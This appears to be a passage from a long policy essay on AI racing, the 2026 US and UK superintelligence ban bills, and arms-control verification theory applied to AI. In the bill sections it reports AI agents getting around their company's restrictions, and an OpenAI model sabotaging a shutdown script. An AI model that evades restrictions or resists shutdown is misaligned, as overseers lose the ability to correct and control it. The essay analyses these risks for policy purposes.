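These arguments are a problem for supporters of a race, because the more decisive they think winning would be, the more they should fear the race. But the arguments don't establish a figure anywhere near 80 per cent, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

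### What governments seem to want

The trust dilemma also requires governments to care much more about survival than about winning. Katzke and Futerman assume this without defending it, because they are testing the case for racing on its own terms. Suppose a government values a lasting standoff with its rival at 100 and total loss at 0, and thinks that racing alone carries a 10 per cent risk of total loss. If it values victory at more than about 111, it will race even when its rival has already stopped. If it thinks the risk is only 1 per cent, a value of 102 is enough. A government that badly wants to dominate, or that thinks superintelligence is fairly safe, is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

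President Trump sounds like the head of such a government. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. This fits earlier American policy. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan later put "Winning the Race" in its title. But politicians exaggerate in public, and Trump might accept a deal if he thought China would keep it.

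The heads of two leading AI companies have stated preferences that fit a trust dilemma. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such statements are easy to make while nobody else is offering to stop, and neither man can commit the United States to anything.

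Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries'. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a drawback of racing, which it would be for most citizens. But a president who expected to control the superintelligence might see it as a benefit. And two governments that both wanted restraint would still race if each believed the other was trying to win. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore better as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do.

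### How competition changes the risk

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but a developer in a hurry may choose to take more risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which both pairs of critics cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish wins permanently. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0, which makes disaster certain if it wins, to 1, which makes disaster impossible. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins.

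In this model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger. The winner also tends to take less care when the teams know more about their own and one another's skill.

The effect is easiest to see in the bitterest sort of race, where each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If skill varies at random between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

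| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When every team knows the others' skill scores, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead in skill. If its skill is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.5, it can take up to 0.4 units of care. If it took more, the runner-up could overtake it by taking none. Closely matched teams therefore take almost no care.

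This gives a leading country an argument for staying in the race even if it could never police anyone else. Suppose three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and everyone knows these figures. The leader takes 0.4 worth of care, matching its lead over the runner-up, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader withdraws, the remaining two are only 0.1 apart, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the runner-up withdraws instead, the leader is 0.5 ahead and can take more care, so the chance falls to 50 per cent. If the weakest team withdraws, the chance stays at 60 per cent.

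But if there are only two teams and one gives up, the other has nobody to beat and can take full care, so the chance of disaster drops to zero. The team that gave up may be unhappy with this outcome, since its rival is now certain to win. A leader's withdrawal can therefore greatly lower or raise the risk, depending on how many serious competitors remain.

The model is very simplified. Real developers don't know how much care would make a powerful AI safe, or whether any amount would. They also care about profits along the way, and finishing first may not be decisive. But the model explains why *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> can differ, in either direction, even if the country doesn't try to restrain anyone.

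### The argument over racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while others don't can dominate them.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. Some other country is racing or is likely to.

They accept all four for the sake of argument and still think racing is a mistake, because it carries five dangers. These are a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, the misuse of an obedient AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that eventually brings society down, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that people come to rely on. The dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. Even if each had only a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent if they were independent.

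Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question two of the assumptions. The winner might not be able to dominate the losers, in which case there is less to gain from racing. A rival also might not race. They concede that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but they argue that a country's own behaviour affects what its rival does. If the United States races, China is more likely to race too, so a government that treats the Chinese programme as a fixed threat will underestimate the risk of racing.

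Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out replies from supporters of racing. AGI that does what people want could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and delaying it would delay those benefits. Slowing AI down may also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them as assistants. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming, so being ahead would matter more.

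The point about safety research is a good objection to stopping very early, before there is anything useful to study, but a weaker one to stopping now, when researchers already have powerful systems they don't fully understand. It also supports building the next system carefully at least as well as it supports building it first. A runaway lead would make winning more valuable, but it would also make a loss of control more likely and give the rival more reason to attack.

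### The American bill

On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence that would not depend on other countries adopting one. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its text covers any system that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is a little narrower than the sponsors' summary from three weeks earlier, which also included systems that match people.

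The bill would also immediately pause work on any AI system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and clear rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

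Applying the test to the bill requires a rough estimate of *p* for American developers. The sponsors point to recent incidents. In July 2026 it emerged that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. These agents were much less capable than a superintelligence and did not cause a catastrophe. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, but it does not provide a figure for *p*.

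Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. To support this objection, critics have to argue that a pause would make others considerably more dangerous, not just that China would carry on. If the Chinese risk is 20 per cent whatever the United States does and the American risk is 10 per cent, a pause lowers the total risk from 28 per cent to 20. With the same American risk, a pause would have to raise the foreign risk from about 11 per cent to 20 to leave the total unchanged.

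If the United States banned the technology, American researchers and investors could move abroad, and the remaining developers could be more evenly matched than they are now. If Trump is right that the United States leads "by a lot", its withdrawal could resemble the case in which the strongest team leaves and the other two compete with each other.

But a pause would reduce the risk from foreign AI development in some ways. Spies could not steal new American systems if nobody was building them, and Katzke and Futerman think theft could let rivals close the gap cheaply. Chinese developers would have less reason to rush. The United States could also keep restricting exports of AI equipment, which the sponsors' summary lists as one way to stop others from building a superintelligence.

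The bill probably lowers the total risk of human extinction. If Chinese domination counts as an equally bad catastrophe, it is much less clear whether the bill lowers the total risk, because the pause would remove an obstacle to that domination.

The test also leaves out the benefits of the technology. ITIF (2026), a science and technology policy think tank, calls a ban a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. A ban can lower the risk of catastrophe and still do more harm than good, especially if the risk was tiny to begin with. Casar is also hopeful about medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would not pause all AI.

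The bill's effects remain largely untested. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a British ban, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get round or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who tried to develop one, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary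 safety code would be a defence. The draft also bans work on getting AI systems to carry out AI research largely by themselves.

Under the draft, however, activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom are not an offence by themselves, so a company could move its project abroad and continue. The risk would then move from *p* to *q*<sub>1</sub> without shrinking. A company that kept a substantial part of the work in the United Kingdom, including the work of organising it, could still break the law.

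Britain has much less of the world's AI development than the United States, so its ban would remove less risk. Suppose British projects have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and everyone else's have a 20 per cent chance. A British ban would lower the total risk from 20.4 per cent to 20 per cent. The ban passes the test easily, since it's unlikely that Britain's building superintelligence would restrain anyone else, but it would make people barely any safer.

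The ban could do more good by encouraging other countries to join. If it raised the chance of a worldwide agreement by five percentage points, and that agreement would halve the foreign risk, the ban would remove another half a percentage point of risk, slightly more than by stopping British projects. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as a first step towards such an agreement. The draft would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement, and to hold a ministerial meeting about it in each half of the year. Britain would have a stronger case for asking other governments to stop if it had stopped itself, though they might not listen.

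The drafters clearly don't expect a British law to keep the country safe on its own. Within six months of the bill becoming law, the government would have to prepare plans for a superintelligence being built or already built, in Britain or abroad. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police and how to keep the government and essential services running, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months. The plans might be useful before the system was finished, but an army could probably do little against a finished superintelligence, which by definition can neutralise armies.

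Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, agrees with other advocates of a ban that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would endanger its builder as much as everyone else. If so, even a country far ahead of its rivals should stop. But a government that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in control will not accept that claim.

The British government refused to back the bill but was considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

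### Whether a ban should wait for the other side

Both bills require the government to seek an international agreement, but neither makes the domestic ban depend on getting one. A country could instead pass a law that applies only while its rival also holds back. Katzke and Futerman discuss such a conditional commitment as a way out of a trust dilemma, and it could also work in a prisoner's dilemma.

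In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the United States bans superintelligence unconditionally, China would get 3 by holding back and 4 by racing alone, so it races. If the United States will hold back only as long as China does, China would get 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from a race, so it holds back. An unconditional ban is more likely to work in a trust dilemma, where a rival that sees the United States stop does not want to race alone.

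A conditional law also has drawbacks. The country's own programme continues, with all its risks, until the other side agrees, and if each country's law depends on the other's, neither may ever take effect. China would have to believe that the United States would keep its commitment. A criminal law is harder to abandon than a promise in a speech, but Congress can repeal it, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment would bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. The United States would also need some way to find out whether China was meeting the condition.

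## Why rivals seldom agree to limits they can check

In 2016 governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Two rivals that each build a thousand missiles may be no safer than if each had built a hundred, and they are much poorer, so both should gain from agreeing to build fewer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom make such agreements.

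Fear of cheating can't be the only reason rivals seldom agree to limits they can check. A state that means to keep its word could end that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, and inspectors cost much less than missiles. Coe and Vaynman think the obstacle is a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections that prove compliance may also reveal secrets an adversary can exploit. For example, someone who checks an air base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

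### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states in a dispute: a developer that could build a new weapon and a monitor that wants to stop it. In each short period, the monitor either attacks or offers the developer a share of what is in dispute. The developer accepts or refuses, and decides whether to work on the weapon. Without a deal, it works on the weapon, because a state that has it gets better offers. The monitor then tolerates this work, arms itself or goes to war.

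In a deal, the developer gives up the work and the monitor makes more generous offers. If the monitor catches the developer cheating, the deal ends and both go back to what they would have done without it. Suppose the monitor has only its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if:

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ −*k* + *δ* × *λ* × *G*

- *δ* is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now.
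- *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects a period of work that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of falling back on an arms race or a war.
- *k* is the cost to the developer of one period's work.
- *G* is what the developer gains from arming successfully rather than being punished.

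The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the developer stands to lose. The monitor can offer the developer at most *S* for complying, because it would do better without a deal than by offering more. The developer loses this reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon.

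Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and the stakes are worth 1 in each period, or 10 over all periods. A war would leave the monitor with 8 and the developer with 1, and destroy the remaining 1, so *S* is 1. Work on the weapon reduces the developer's payoff by 0.05 a period and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the weapon would raise the developer's share to 5, *G* is 4. The right side is then 0.31, and the monitor needs a 27 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period. If the weapon would raise the developer's share to 9, *G* is 8 and the monitor needs a chance of about 72 per cent.

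| Chance of success per period | Gain from arming (*G*) | Detection needed per period | Chance that a persistent cheat arms before the monitor catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 27% | 29% |
| 10% | 8 | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 4 | 68% | 27% |
| 20% | 8 | No rate is enough | – |

Monitoring can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In the first row, a developer that kept trying to arm itself would succeed in time in more than a quarter of cases, but it would risk a lot, so it does slightly better by complying.

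Limits on more decisive weapons need closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is therefore easier to police than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a country that is allowed a hundred. A ban on superintelligence would set a limit of zero on something that many people expect to be decisive.

In the last row, the developer is so likely to succeed in a single period that it would cheat even if the monitor were certain to notice. Coe and Vaynman rule out such cases by assuming periods are short enough that the monitor can always respond before the developer gets very far. This assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build.

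### What inspectors add and what they give away

Inspectors raise *τ*. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether each side was complying, some level of imperfect inspection would always make a deal possible, even if the rivals were ambitious and did not trust each other.

But inspectors usually learn other things too, which changes the condition in two ways. Suppose that what they see would improve the monitor's result in a war from 8 to 8.5 and lower the developer's from 1 to 0.7. War is now less wasteful, so *S* falls to 0.8, and *G* rises to 4.3 because punishment hurts the developer more. When inspections reveal such secrets, the monitor therefore needs a 41 per cent chance of detection, up from 27 per cent.

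There is also a second condition, because the monitor might use what it has learned to attack, and the developer might throw the inspectors out and start building:

1 + *δ* × *M* − *k* + *δ* × [*λ* × *N* + (1 − *λ*) × *P*] ≤ 1 / (1 − *δ*)

Here *M* is what the monitor would get from a war fought using what the inspectors had learned. *N* is what the developer would get once armed, and *P* is what it would get if it expelled the inspectors and then failed to arm. The right side is the total the two states have to share. If their best ways of breaking the deal are together worth more than that, no division of the stakes can satisfy both. In the illustration, *N* is 5 and *P* is 1, so *M* can rise from 8 to at most about 8.66 before a deal becomes impossible. If inspections would raise *M* to 9, no deal can include them, however good they are at finding weapons.

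Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without a deal, the developer in their model keeps inspectors out even though everybody knows it is arming. It does this to protect its chances in a war rather than to hide the weapon.

The trade-off between checking a ban and protecting military secrets depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium are large, slow and few. Turning the material into bombs is quick and might happen at any of dozens of military bases, so checking a ban on that step would expose far more. Inspections are also safer for a country where private firms own the relevant sites and newspapers already print most of what an inspector could learn.

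### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. Both governments would have been far better off with a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed.

American intelligence could not have checked such a deal alone. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, and outsiders learned of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Inspectors would have had to go everywhere, including Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide a laboratory. They would also have had to question the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam's life.

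At the same time, the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces and security offices. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

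This is persuasive evidence that Saddam had a reason to block inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also write that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to believe. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and got into some of the palaces, but the invasion began four months later. A government that wants to remove a regime may not be satisfied by proof that the regime has disarmed. The trade-off was also so severe partly because the United States was trying to depose Saddam, which made inspections more dangerous to him.

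### Warships and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually where anyone near the shipyard could see them. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". A navy could have cheated by a few hundred tons, but that would not have won it a war.

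The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up a large army in weeks. Inspectors could have tracked this, as Allied officials had in defeated Germany, and France insisted that any wider agreement include inspections. Britain refused them because it was weaker than it looked. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to protect France from German attack, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

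The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan changed their policies. The German case also shows that monitoring a country is not enough to enforce limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not punish it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, punishment follows detection automatically.

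### Missiles in the Cold War

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, with inspections to check it. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit these missiles without inspectors, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites.

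*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives another reason for the same change. American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962 but had trouble telling military missiles from rockets that launched spacecraft, since both used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were bigger and stood on well-known pads. Both explanations are probably right, but it's uncomfortable that two studies that share an author credit the same success mainly to different causes.

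The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows more directly how this trade-off can affect negotiations. The missiles were small and moved on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors could then have walked around American factories. In the second round, the Americans proposed continuous inspection of a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

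### What these cases can and cannot show

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their wide range of periods, weapons and countries. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real. Officials wrote about it in private, where they had less reason to pretend, and it appeared in both a British cabinet committee in the 1930s and a dictatorship in the 1990s. The best evidence comes from comparing two attempts to limit the same weapon, but other things changed between them. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds on intermediate-range missiles, and he wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. He might have accepted more intrusive inspections than his predecessors whatever the scheme.

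We cannot tell from these cases how often the trade-off prevents a deal. Coe and Vaynman picked a few important arms races rather than a random sample, and they already knew how each race had ended when they judged how severe the trade-off had been. The 40 per cent is the share of spending in races where the trade-off came up at some point, not the share that inspections could have saved. Some governments simply want to win, and others may complain about spies to avoid admitting that they mean to cheat.

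### Telling uses apart

To avoid picking cases, Vaynman and Volpe looked at every technology that states have used in modern times for weapons or the vehicles that carry them. They found 24, which they split into 29 episodes because some changed a good deal over the years. Nearly all are dual-use, with civilian as well as military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states have limited some and not others. Vaynman and Volpe think two features matter.

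How hard a limit is to check depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

Whether rivals accept inspections also depends on how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Nuclear plants are separate from most other things a country wants to keep secret. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet spies would pose as nuclear inspectors and steal industrial secrets, but they didn't expect the spies to learn much about the German army. An inspector who examines drones or satellites, however, may learn about dozens of other weapons and products.

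| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | Cyber weapons, drones, recent biotechnology and space technology: almost no agreements |

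Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons were in it. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban them three times between 1978 and 1989, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections would reveal too much about American satellites.

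The pattern in the table is impressive, but Vaynman and Volpe had to judge each technology's features knowing what had happened to it. They place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone, where agreements should fail, yet almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They reply that the convention has no way of checking compliance. That is true, and the Soviet Union exploited it, but it means the theory is better at predicting whether states can check an agreement than whether they will sign one.

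### Value, clarity and the number of countries

States also have to want a limit. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it is. Arms control therefore works best on weapons that states have little need for. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but most countries have given up gas and nine still have nuclear weapons, because gas is much less useful.

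Superintelligence does badly on this test if leaders expect it to win wars for them. If they expect to lose control of it, it has no military value, and rival leaders are in the trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. No army depends on superintelligence yet, which helps. Governments have agreed in advance not to use blinding lasers or put nuclear weapons on the seabed, and Lamberth and Scharre think these agreements may have been easier to reach because armed forces had not come to rely on those weapons.

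Four further conditions determine whether a limit can work:

1. The rule has to be clear. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead.
2. States must be able to keep to it. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint was over.
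3. They must be able to check on one another, by inspections or by their own intelligence.
4. The fewer countries it needs, the better. Two superpowers could settle most questions in the Cold War.

A ban on superintelligence might need only a few countries at first, since few can build the largest systems. Defining what it prohibits would be harder. The ban on blinding lasers covers only weapons specifically designed to blind people. A similar rule based on purpose would do little to stop a company that set out to build a helpful assistant and accidentally produced something much more capable.

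The wartime bombing also shows the danger of accidents. Neither government had decided to end the restraint, but a deal that depends on punishing every violation can collapse because of a navigator's error.

### Could anyone recognise a superintelligence project?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, which satellites cannot detect. Armies and businesses will also use AI for almost everything, so governments will not want foreign inspectors examining it. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

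Dodge and Hochberg agree, and add an objection about China. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their argument is roughly:

1. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty on AI.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.
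3. Inspectors could not prove it, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and fraudulent emails at noon.
4. So a treaty would slow down the United States while China, which is behind, caught up.

The third premise matters most. If inspectors could detect violations quickly, China's intentions would be much less important, because a government planning to cheat has little to gain from a deal under which it expects to be caught and punished. Dodge and Hochberg's example is also about using an existing model, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to catch somebody building a new one.

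A complete ban would not have to separate military from civilian projects, because it would forbid both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. Between the wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to distinguish civilian lorries from military ones. But the economy would then have had to do without lorries. A limit on all very large training runs would also make cheating easier to see, but it would stop some harmless and valuable work.

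Inspectors would then need to tell a very large training run from a smaller one. Lamberth and Scharre think this is more promising, because nobody can train a leading model on a few smuggled chips, so the controls could work even if some chips got through. But a data centre may train models or only run them for customers, and to find out which, foreign inspectors might have to examine a company's most valuable secrets. Software also changes faster than missiles, and a laboratory could alter its system as soon as the inspectors had left.

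The limit would also go out of date. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on one image recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that needs 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today would need about a sixteenth of that in three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and negotiators would have to agree on each reduction.

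Dodge and Hochberg reject inspections and ceilings on computing power, but they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. These positions are compatible, because an export control works at the border, while a treaty also requires knowing how the chips already in China are used. There is still some tension between them, since officials who can track chips well enough to keep them out of China should also be able to count many of them. Dodge and Hochberg admit, though, that some restricted chips get past the present controls. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted chips.

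States sometimes cheat on arms treaties, but cheating does not always prevent further agreements. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that the Soviet Union violated two arms treaties by developing a forbidden missile and a forbidden radar. The United States still negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Soviet government had corrected either violation. This precedent is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a single secret success might put the cheat permanently ahead, whereas one extra radar did not threaten to decide the Cold War.

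Dodge and Hochberg are also right that the United States would be easier to watch than China. American companies talk to journalists, and their employees leave and sue them. China would have to accept more inspections to give the same assurance, and so would give up more secrecy. There was a similar imbalance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans asked for inspections, and the Soviets resisted them for decades, until the two sides found a version both could accept.

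Dodge and Hochberg instead propose that the United States go "as quickly as possible". Yet they also describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 with one. Denying chips to China would do nothing to stop a system in California from behaving this way.

### Accidents that happen before anyone can respond

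In Coe and Vaynman's model, a new weapon does harm by shifting the balance of power, so nobody else suffers while the developer is still working on it. If the work fails, the developer has wasted its money and the monitor is no worse off. An AI system that escaped during training, however, would do its damage while still in development.

Suppose that in the first illustration each period of work also carries a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe. With the monitor detecting 27 per cent of attempts, a persistent cheat would work for about three periods before succeeding or being caught, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be nearly 3 per cent. Detection reduces the risk by shortening that time, but it can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

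The risk might also make cheating less attractive, if the developer believes in it. If the developer thinks each period of work carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating falls from 27 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if the danger is real and the developer dismisses it, the monitor still needs a 27 per cent chance of detection and faces the danger as well. Persuading a rival that the risk is real could therefore help a ban as much as adding many inspectors.

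Coe and Vaynman also treat invasion, sanctions and counter-arming as interchangeable, because any of them can restore the balance of power. But these responses have very different effects on the risk of accidents. If the United States had discovered the Soviet anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk and responded by reopening its own, it would have restored the balance but doubled the number of plants that could leak. Similarly, a monitor that responds to a secret superintelligence project by starting its own may make a catastrophe more likely.

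For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how others use them rather than whether others have them. A government could see a rival's drone ship ram another vessel even though it cannot see the ship's code. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this means responding only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable with drones, but not with an accident that left nobody able to respond.

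### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese State Council's account includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI.

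Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was one official's spoken account, unlike the texts published in September.

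Even a written promise to limit AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons would be very hard to check. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably could not observe such a limit. An American general could not tell from a Chinese missile launch whether an officer had considered the order for ten minutes or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

The incident channel is more modest, but it could help with accidents, as the 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents was meant to. It doesn't need inspectors, but it still involves a small trade-off between transparency and security, because a government that reports an AI system's escape also reveals that it had built a system capable of escaping. The government would have to send the warning while it was still investigating and might still hope to keep the escape secret.

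## Detecting violations: nuclear material, pathogens and computing power

Inspectors can miss a violation, accuse a country that has complied, or find the evidence too late for anyone to act on it. Reducing one of these failures often makes another more likely. If inspectors treat every odd reading as a sign of cheating, they will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent countries.

False alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors visit 100 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. They have a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheat and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each honest site. On average they will raise about five false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so each alarm has only about a 15 per cent chance of being real. That is enough to justify a second visit, but not an air strike.

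A warning also has to arrive in time for a response. The time available depends on how quickly a violator could finish the weapon, which nuclear inspectors have worked out in some detail.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA starts from what it calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains the explosion. The Iranian stockpile that inspectors can no longer find contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs.

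The agency then sets a goal for how soon its inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One to three months | Three months |
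| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

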